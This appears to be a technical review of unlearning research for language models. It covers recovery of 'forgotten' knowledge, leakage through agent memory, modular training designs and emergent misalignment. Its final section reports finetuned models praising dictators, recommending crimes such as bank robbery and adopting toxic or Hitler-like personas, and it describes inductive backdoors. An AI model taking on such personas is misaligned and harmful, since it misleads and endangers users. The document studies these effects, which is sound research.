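An unlearned model may fail to answer because the knowledge is gone, or because the training has blocked it from reaching the output. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Suppose a model learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards would show no predictable difference between the two cases. In symbols,

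I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger estimated this with a retraining test:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts.
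4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining can't teach the model the last fifth of the facts, so if they come back, they must still have been in the weights. The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Even complete removal wouldn't bring this to zero, because a model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly.

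In a 2024 study, every unlearning method tested failed to remove facts learned in pretraining. With gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was at least 88% at settings that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was made so strong that retain accuracy dropped to 25%, the model still recovered most of the years it had been trained to forget.

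The results were different for facts learned in finetuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays for invented people, then tried to make it forget the birthdays. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. Tests that first teach a model invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

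They also checked that the test can detect hidden knowledge by trying it on a model that they knew still held the facts. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, but the retraining test raised it to 83%.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't measure the removal of a skill such as programming.

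### Why forgotten knowledge comes back

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined individual neurons, meaning single numbers in the model's internal vectors, to find out why forgotten answers can return. They estimated each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer by multiplying its value by the gradient of the answer's probability. If unlearning erased a fact, the neurons that make the answer likely should lose their influence. With most methods, these neurons mostly kept their influence, while other neurons began to suppress the answer. Later training can disturb the suppressing neurons, and the answer then comes back.

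Yang and colleagues added a penalty to gradient difference that discourages this new suppression. They tested it on Llama 3.2 3B with facts about celebrities. Each unlearned model at first scored 0% on these facts. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, the models' accuracy on the rest was 53% with RMU, 48% with ordinary gradient difference, 18% with NPO and 15% with the new penalty.

Xiao and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A model's vectors for forget text vary mostly along a few directions that many examples share. Unlearning mainly changes the vectors along these directions, and retraining on a few examples easily changes them back. Using a simplified linear model of training, they derived the share of the change that retraining reverses:

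share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−a σ² n)

Here σ² is how much the vectors vary along a direction, n is the number of retraining steps and a is a constant. If the vectors vary 100 times as much along one direction as along another, then by the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 3% along the second.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves the shared directions out when computing the loss, so training makes its changes elsewhere. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking makes the feed-forward blocks' outputs on forget text perpendicular to the original outputs, and CIR filters shared directions out of each weight update. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on Deeb and Roger's test, using the cybersecurity questions.

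| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other questions | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | Not given | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Standard RMU still failed the test in 2026, but with the best combination, the score recovered by less than six points and MMLU hardly changed. The choice of directions matters, since leaving out the same number of random directions gave a score of 37.6% after retraining. Xiao and colleagues mainly tested recovery through retraining, so their results don't rule out recovering the knowledge by other methods.

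An owner can also restore unlearned knowledge by accident. Yoon and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They made a model unlearn ten of these authors, then finetuned it on harmless questions. The model recovered the forgotten names more readily after training on similarly worded questions about other authors than after training on different questions about the same authors. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced this effect. A company that finetunes an unlearned model on its own forms could undo some of the unlearning, even if the forms are unrelated to the forgotten subject.

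Some removed knowledge returns without any further training. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) gave models a second attempt at biology questions from WMDP that they had got wrong, with their first answer excluded. A model with no relevant knowledge would pick the right one of the three remaining options a third of the time. After unlearning by gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B did so 68% of the time.

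With RMU the figure was 37%, close to chance. But when Pan and Wang told the RMU model that its answer was wrong and left all four options open, it changed its answer only 18% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the original model. They suspect RMU makes a model rigid on the subject without erasing what it knows. This rigidity could be a nuisance in an agent that has to respond to corrections.

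### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when unlearning produces almost perfect behaviour. They pretrained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Two models can evidently give almost the same outputs while their weights contain different knowledge.

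They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the oracle's outputs, a method known as distillation. This model learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so distillation had passed on the behaviour without the hidden knowledge.

A developer doesn't have an oracle but can use an unlearned model as the teacher. Its predictions about Korean text are uninformative, so the student learns little Korean from them. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the distilled student relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than the unlearned model did, sometimes nearly as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. On arithmetic, RMU was worse than another method at removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, and its distilled student was also less robust.

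The drawback is the cost, since the student has to learn everything from the beginning. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

N is a set of random weights, β sets their size and α controls the amount of damage. With α = 0 the copy is intact, and with α = β = 1 it is an entirely new model. Distillation then repairs the copy. More damage makes the repaired model slower to relearn the removed knowledge, but the repair takes more compute.

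At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it. Still, few companies would spend more than half the cost of pretraining to honour one deletion request. The method makes most sense for a developer who was going to distil the model anyway, for instance to get a smaller version that is cheaper to run.

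The evidence for UNDO is weaker on a more realistic model, Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. UNDO made WMDP knowledge slower to return, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, as they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

### Secrets in prompts and search results

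Removing knowledge from the weights, even perfectly, leaves an agent's other sources untouched. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) put invented personal details in an agent's weights, its prompt or a store it could search, and inspected the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and summaries as well as its final answers. When the details were in the prompt or the store, they appeared somewhere in this record for 22 to 86% of queries. In one case, a filter removed a date of birth from the agent's answer, but the database result the agent had just read still contained it.

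Even if a customer never sees that database result, the harness may save it in a transcript, and the agent could later write a new note from that transcript. The result therefore matters to an owner who has promised to delete the date.

Yu and colleagues also tested 20 published methods on details stored in the weights, which is what the methods were designed for. None demonstrably removed the details. Some models still gave the details when asked, some agents stopped working properly, and others didn't match a model retrained without the details. A different approach did achieve selective forgetting under this test, but it corrupts the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged.

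### Backflow between weights and memory

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "backflow" for information that is deleted from one part of an agent and then returns from another. Suppose a clinic removes a patient's diagnosis from a model's weights but leaves it in the agent's notes. The harness retrieves the note, the model uses it in a reply, and the agent saves a summary of the conversation. If the clinic later trains the model on saved conversations, the diagnosis returns to the weights. Information can also flow the other way, if the model reproduces something from its training and the agent saves it in a memory the clinic had already cleaned.

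Their method clears the memory before changing the weights, so that old records can't interfere with the change. The software keeps a graph of which records came from which. When an owner deletes a note, the software blocks it from searches, follows the links to summaries and other derived records, and removes those that have no other source.

A record with several sources remains and may still contain the deleted claim. The software can mark the record as outdated, but that doesn't rewrite it.

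For the weights, the method minimises

L = L_retain + λτ² · average over the forget set of D_KL(p_current ‖ p_random)

D_KL measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another, λ sets the importance of forgetting, and τ smooths the probabilities. The target, p_random, comes from an untrained model with random weights, so the model being edited learns to be about as uncertain on the forget set as the untrained one.

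Wang and colleagues tested this on a medical model with 8 billion weights and a memory of exam questions. In a test of the memory, accuracy on 100 questions to be forgotten fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy on retained questions rose from 54% to 56%. The next table shows results for the whole system. Membership AUC measures how well someone could tell from the model's errors whether a question was in its training data, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

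| What they cleaned | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on unseen questions | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the weights and the memory brought the AUC closest to 0.5, which suggests that each part contributes. But cleaning the memory after changing the weights lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions by only 1.3 points, so these accuracy figures are not strong evidence that backflow was a problem in this system.

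Wang and colleagues count lower accuracy on the 100 forgotten questions as better, which conflicts with the ideal of matching a model retrained without them. The original model answered 91% of unseen questions correctly, so a retrained model would probably get about 91% of the forgotten ones right too. By that standard, 73% is too low. The AUC is a better measure here because a retrained model should score about 0.5 on it.

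### AUBench and the complete agent

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, present AUBench, which adds a memory and a search tool to the TOFU questions. Models that had learned about all 200 fictional authors through finetuning had to forget ten of them. Lin and colleagues then asked 200 questions about the forgotten authors and 3,800 about the others. They scored each answer by the words it shared with a reference answer:

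F1 = 2 × number of shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The table gives the average scores for Qwen3 8B as percentages. A lower forget score and a higher retain score are better.

| Method | Scores for | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | Forget set | 43.6 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| | Retain set | 43.4 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
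| Gradient difference | Forget set | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| | Retain set | 32.0 | 52.6 | 5.3 | 45.3 |
| KL minimisation | Forget set | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 |
| | Retain set | 19.1 | 48.8 | 18.7 | 63.0 |
| NPO | Forget set | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| | Retain set | 24.7 | 51.6 | 15.1 | 52.8 |

Lin and colleagues found that KL minimisation had the lowest forget score (lower is better) when they tested the model alone, but the highest in the complete agent. A developer who tested only the model would have chosen the method that was worst at forgetting once the agent was running. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the three methods ranked in the same order in both tests.

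With search alone, the retain scores fell too, so the low forget scores aren't a sign of better forgetting. After unlearning with gradient difference, for example, the Qwen model gave an empty answer to more than half the questions.

Search results can't explain the high score of 36.9 either, because the KL model in the complete agent used the search tool for only 0.5% of questions about forgotten authors. Yet its forget score was 6.8 points higher than with memory alone, and its retain score 14.2 points higher. Just having the tool available seems to have changed how the model wrote its answers.

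### Did the memory contain the forgotten authors?

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed from the weights. But according to the caption of their main figure, the memory and web stores "contain no record of the forget entity". In their description of the dataset, however, they say they built the agent's external records from all 200 authors, which would include the ten forgotten ones.

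If the stores included those ten authors, the agent could have looked up answers that nobody had deleted. That would be a failure of the agent, but it wouldn't show what remained in the weights. If the caption is correct, the answers can't have come from the memory. Either the retrieved text about other authors helped the model recall facts still in its weights, or the scores rose without the model recovering any facts.

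The scores fit the caption better. KL minimisation hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B, whose forget score fell from 49.8 to 47.9. Adding memory raised the model's retain score from 50.4 to 71.2, but its forget score fell slightly, to 45.9. If the memory had held facts about both groups of authors, both scores should have gone up.

One of the paper's examples is harder to reconcile with the caption. The reference answer to a question about Raven Marais, one of the authors to be forgotten, mentioned that the author's father was a lawyer and the mother a zoologist. After NPO, the Qwen model left out both jobs when it answered without memory, but correctly mentioned the mother's when it had memory. That detail could have come from a stored record or from the weights.

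The same example shows that a score based on shared words is a poor measure of knowledge. With the search tool, the model described a different author and still scored 16.9%, about the average for the KL model on its own. That model was so badly damaged that it also scored only 19.1 on the authors it was supposed to remember. With the tool, records about other authors may have helped the model write answers in the right form, which would raise the score even if every fact was wrong.

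The forget score of the model alone was a poor guide to the complete agent's score, whichever account of the stores is correct. The results don't show where the agent's answers came from. They also can't show how much effect unlearning had on the agent, because Lin and colleagues never gave the original model the memory or the search tool.

Testing the original model in the complete agent would fill that gap. A comparison with a model that had never learned about the ten authors would also fill it. The benchmark's design includes this comparison, but the main results don't. To settle the contradiction about the stores, someone would only need to search them for the ten names.

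## Models built so that knowledge can be edited separately

Ordinary training stores facts and skills in the same weights, so unlearning often leaves knowledge in place, and long runs of edits can ruin a model. A developer can instead separate certain knowledge during training by keeping it in a database, giving it its own part of the weights, or leaving it out of the training data.

### Keeping facts in a database from the start

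Deleting a document from an agent's files leaves any copy of its facts that the model learned in training. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to prevent that copy from forming. Their procedure, now called limited memory language modelling, has four steps:

1. Mark the facts. GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on those annotations then marked up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
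2. Build the database. Each fact becomes an entry such as (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769. There were 54.6 million entries.
3. Add lookups to the training text. After "Napoleon was born on" comes a database query, then the returned date, then the rest of the sentence.
4. Pretrain on this text, but leave the returned values out of the error score.

Training therefore never pushes the model to produce the returned date from memory. The sentence itself repeats the date, but by then the model can copy it. When the model is used, it writes a query and the software returns the closest entry, or "unknown" if no entry is similar enough.

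The table shows results for models with 382 million weights. One test checks the facts in biographies that the model writes, and in the other, the model completes short factual statements.

| Model | Correct facts in biographies | Statements completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained with the database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| The same model, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

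With the database, the small model came close to Llama 2 7B, which scored 34.0% on biographies. Without the database, the model still completed 38.5% of the statements. Some of these completions may be good guesses, since a statement about "an Indian" film professional might end in "actor", but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

Using the database did not lower the average score on five tests of general language understanding, which was 37.8% with the database and 37.7% without it. However, guessing would score 30.7%, so the tests could not have shown a large loss of ability.

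To test deletion, the researchers used TOFU's questions about fictional authors and removed the entries for 5% of the data. By the benchmark's statistical test, the edited model was indistinguishable from one that had never learned about those authors, and its other knowledge was unaffected. The researchers ran this experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, an existing model they had converted to use lookups. The model learned the invented facts only after the conversion, so the result doesn't show that deleting an entry would remove a fact learned in its original pretraining.

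In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the design to facts that don't fit a simple entry. The software searches the store using the model's internal vector instead of a written query, then inserts the best-matching text. With 360 million weights and a store of about 240 million items from Wikipedia, the model scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions. It scored 0.5% with the store switched off, and an ordinary model of the same size scored 1.3%. The 21.7% score was about level with GPT-4o mini's, although the benchmark is meant to measure what models know without looking things up.

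Most of the model's errors on another set of questions came from retrieving the wrong item. Finetuning could make this worse, because it changes the vectors that the model uses to search. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the store afterwards. Deletion also takes more work than in the earlier design, because the store has a separate item for every marked passage, so a fact that appears in 50 documents can have 50 items.

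A database edit changes only the entries it targets, so it doesn't update related facts. If someone changes France's capital to Lyon, the entries that put the embassies in Paris stay as they were.

### Updating only the memory slots a fact uses

A memory layer keeps new knowledge inside the model but confines it to a few places. It replaces a feed-forward block with a large table of slots, each with a learned key k_i and a learned value v_i. For an input x, the layer computes a query q(x), finds the slots whose keys match it best, and combines their values:

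y = Σ s_i v_i, where the weights s_i come from the match between k_i and q(x)

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) puts one such layer, with a million slots, into a model with 1.3 billion weights. For each token, the model runs four lookups in parallel and reads 32 slots in each.

Training all the slots that a new fact reads still causes a lot of forgetting, because some of them also help with grammar or general knowledge. The method therefore scores each slot by how specific it is to the new text:

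score(i) = (share of reads that go to slot i) × log((B + 1) / (b_i + 1))

B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b_i is the number of those batches that read slot i. If a slot gets 2% of the reads for a new fact but every background batch also reads it, the logarithm is log(1) = 0, so the slot scores zero and stays fixed. A slot that gets only 0.5% of the reads for the fact, but is read by just nine background batches, scores 0.005 × log(1001/10), or about 0.023. Training changes the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

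Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then measured how far the models' scores fell on NaturalQuestions, a different set of general-knowledge questions.

| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. It used a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), but it also forgot less when all three methods used the same optimiser. LoRA did badly even though its adapter is small, possibly because an adapter affects every input that passes through it.

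The paraphrases of a fact and the question about it typically had 100 to 500 slots in common, and other facts can use the same slots, so a slot isn't like a database entry that holds a single fact. Restoring the slots' old values might remove the fact, but it would also undo anything the model had stored there since. The experiments tested adding facts, not removing them. Lin and colleagues ultimately want to use the method for learning skills such as programming, which the experiments also didn't test.

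Developers may be able to add memory layers to a model after pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) does this and reports little forgetting. In the same tests, full finetuning taught the models little and badly damaged their performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### Steering a subject into weights that can be removed

Gradient routing controls which weights each training example can change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) add neurons to a model, steer what it learns from chosen text into those neurons, and delete them after training. Brief finetuning then repairs the damage caused by the deletion.

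They first tried this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it had learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, the method removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the labelled ones did. The method also made the model perform worse on other stories, and the drop grew with the amount of text they routed.

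In a larger model, with 700 million weights, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the neurons at first raised the prediction error by 1.9 on ordinary web text and 1.7 on virology text. After the repair and retraining on two virology examples, the increase was 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on virology text. The virology figure was nearly the same when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the method had also made the model worse at predicting other words in virology text.

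Cloud and colleagues attribute this to "absorption". Training on labelled text creates useful features in the chosen neurons. When the model is later trained on related unlabelled text, those features already help to predict it, so other weights have less to learn.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, through Anthropic's fellowship programme and described it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and, in each layer, reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology.

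| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only those reserved for biology |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except those reserved for biology | The same ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The method in the middle row trains the model to work without its biology weights, so setting them to zero after training does little harm to its performance on other subjects. The method needed about 5 to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same error on general text.

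Shilov and colleagues then finetuned the model on biology to see how quickly it would relearn the subject. It took 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's level, as did a model trained without articles on biology or neighbouring subjects. A model unlearned with RMU took only 50 steps. The masked model's advantage may be partly due to its being slightly weaker overall, since its lead over a model trained without biology articles disappeared late in finetuning when both started equally good at general text.

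They measured leakage in a separate experiment that removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. With 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabelled, the model learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of that number. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. But English and Spanish are much easier to tell apart than biology and medicine.

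Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the idea up to a model with 5 billion weights. For each restricted subject, including virology and cybersecurity, they added a small module to every feed-forward block, and the developer can switch each subject on or off in the finished model. A developer can therefore train one model and offer it to a hospital with virology switched on and to the public with it switched off.

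They express performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. When every document was labelled, the modules performed nearly as well as separate models trained on filtered data. LoRA adapters added to a model that had never seen the restricted subjects also came close, but they interfered with one another when several were on at once.

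When half the training data had no labels, the modules did better than filtering or LoRA. The ratio on subjects that should have been missing was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with either of the other methods. The relearning test was mild, using only about half a million tokens of finetuning, and each of the largest models was trained only once.

### Leaving the material out

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter flags documents with at least two terms from a list of warning words. In one version, a small classifier then restores the harmless ones. The stronger version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

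O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of finetuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what the best unlearned models withstood.

The filter was crude, however. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. More accurate labels would cost more. A developer who wants to restore the knowledge has to train the model on it.

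Adding false documents didn't strengthen the filter. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed invented, incorrect biology into the last stage of training, much as synthetic document finetuning does, the models' scores on dangerous biology often rose. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess multiple-choice answers better.

A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if it appears in the context window. When the researchers put a paper's abstract there, the filtered models answered questions about it well. In an agent, a search tool or an old note could supply the same text. A company could also benefit from this by keeping sensitive material in a database and opening it only to trusted users.

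Filtering seems to work for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn such tendencies without any specific knowledge.

### How far knowledge and reasoning can be separated

The main objection to all these designs is that knowledge and ability overlap. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Removing all of it makes the model useless to a biologist, but a model that has lost only the most dangerous part may be able to work that part out from what remains.

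The experiments do show that knowledge of different topics overlaps. In one of Roland and colleagues' tests, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines still reached a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, because it had learned most of what it needed from other stories. On Wikipedia, removing only biology articles made a model worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective gradient masking preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than a filter that removed them too, and it also removed more knowledge of biology. A better method can therefore reduce the loss in neighbouring subjects without eliminating it.

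Larger models may be easier to divide. When Roland and colleagues increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, performance on the excluded subjects fell further below normal, while performance on the others stayed close to normal. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which carries over to any subject, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge. Some evidence also suggests that reasoning needs less factual knowledge than large models have. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that does well on mathematics without the broad memorisation that usually comes from training on trillions of tokens.

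These results answer the objection fairly well for isolated facts. Almost no other knowledge depends on a customer's date of birth, so moving it to a database should do the model very little harm. The evidence is weaker for a whole science. Most of it comes from measuring how well small models predict text, which can't show whether a much more capable model could infer a missing fact.

### Choosing before training

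Most of these designs require a decision before pretraining, when the developer may not know what someone will later want to change. Filtering and gradient routing need a list of subjects in advance. A database needs only a rule for which kinds of fact to store, so its owner can decide years later which entry to delete. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan aim for similar flexibility inside the weights in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). According to Roland and colleagues, the 2026 method gives many individual facts their own removable sets of weights.

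It is also unclear whether the separation lasts. Roland and colleagues didn't test how their modules respond to post-training, which could strengthen or weaken the separation.

Some methods can start from an already trained model. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) leaves the original weights frozen, puts changeable facts in an outside store, and uses a retrieved answer only if it passes a separate reliability check. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes what a model learns in later training into removable adapters, and has done so with models of up to 32 billion weights. A company that licenses an existing model could use such methods to keep its own additions removable, but what the model learned in pretraining would stay mixed together in the original weights.

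## Changing a model's character

A developer who changes a model's character usually wants the change to be narrow. A company might want its assistant to be blunter about bad business plans but just as honest and careful as before. This is harder than editing an isolated fact, because finetuning a model on one habit can change its behaviour on subjects the finetuning data didn't cover.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

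Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known example by accident. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which led to an article in *Nature* in 2026, they finetuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 coding requests with replies. Each reply contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do if they ruled the world.

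Some of the answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well-meaning it was) and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The better-known figure of 20% therefore partly reflects the choice of questions.

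Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the replies contained secure code. In the other, the code had the same flaws as in the main experiment, but the user requested it for a security course. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither control produced the harmful answers. The second is more informative because the code was nearly identical to that in the main experiment, and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed.

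In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on the correct answers stayed aligned, while those trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the data would be more likely to miss them.

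A tiny change to the weights can alter a model's character. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which has 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, can cause emergent misalignment. ROME's edit to a single fact is also rank 1, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much behaviour it affects.

The contrast with the security course doesn't always appear. Nadaf finetuned Qwen2.5 14B on both versions of the data and found that 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the version for the course. These rates are low, so the comparison may be weak evidence about larger models, but it shows that the apparent reason for a habit doesn't reliably determine how far the habit spreads.

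### Old bird names and a new identity

The training data doesn't have to contain anything harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), the same group finetuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from *Birds of America*, a book from 1838. The finetuned model behaved as if it were in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For instance, it described the telegraph as a recent invention.

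Another dataset had 90 questions and answers about a person's tastes and life. Each answer was harmless and could have applied to many people, but all of them matched Adolf Hitler. After training on them, the model answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

A reviewer reading either dataset line by line would have found no reason to reject it. But the bird-name effect was much weaker in open models, so how much such data changes a model's identity depends on the model.

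*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a report from OpenAI that a quirk trained into one persona can surface throughout a deployed model.

### Why a new speaker may be simpler than an exception

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, including honest experts, con artists and Victorian naturalists. Finetuning it on insecure code could teach it to remain an honest assistant except that it puts flaws in code, or it could make the model more inclined to write as the kind of person who would add such flaws. Either change would lower the error on the training data. The second needs less new learning, because pretraining has already taught the model how such people write, but it also affects answers about everything else.

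Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of this. For two possible speakers,

odds after n examples = odds before × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

Suppose a malicious speaker starts out 1,000 times less likely than an honest one, but each flawed answer is twice as likely to come from the malicious one. Ten flawed answers multiply the odds of a malicious speaker by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. After 20, the odds favour the malicious speaker by about 1,000 to 1. An assistant that sabotages code but is otherwise honest would explain the examples just as well, but it starts with much worse odds because such speakers are rare in ordinary text.

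The same calculation explains the security-course control. An honest teacher would also write flawed code for a class, so each example has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the odds stay about the same. The numbers are invented, and finetuning doesn't compute these odds. The question is whether training has a similar effect inside a real model.

### Evidence for a change of speaker

Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vector down into a few active "features" from a large set, here 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad data and picked out the ones that had increased most. They tested each of these by adding its direction to the model's vectors or subtracting it, a technique called steering.

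The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave much better. Its activity also perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. Several other influential features involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

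Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it also became misaligned. The model learned only from scores, with no malicious text to imitate, so it had probably learned the behaviour earlier. A version without safety training sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

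Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions exist before the harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answers through an unmodified Qwen2.5 14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the model's internal vectors in the two runs gave a small set of directions that were largely the same for four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's vectors throughout finetuning on bad advice, and separately added them to a model without that finetuning.

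| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Finetuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona directions removed during training | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed during training | 27.5% |
| Not finetuned, with the persona directions added | Up to 45.4% |

Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice at all, so the experiment doesn't separate the narrow habit from its wider effects. It covers only one model, but it is still good evidence that the training used something the model already had.

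Removing the directions was much less effective after training. When Nadaf removed them from the finetuned model as it wrote its answers, misalignment fell by only about a third. Three attempts to edit them out of the weights failed. After one edit, Nadaf extracted the persona directions again and found about 97% of them in the part that the edit was supposed to have cleared. All three edits targeted weight directions that barely overlap with the ones finetuning had changed, so a better-aimed edit might work.

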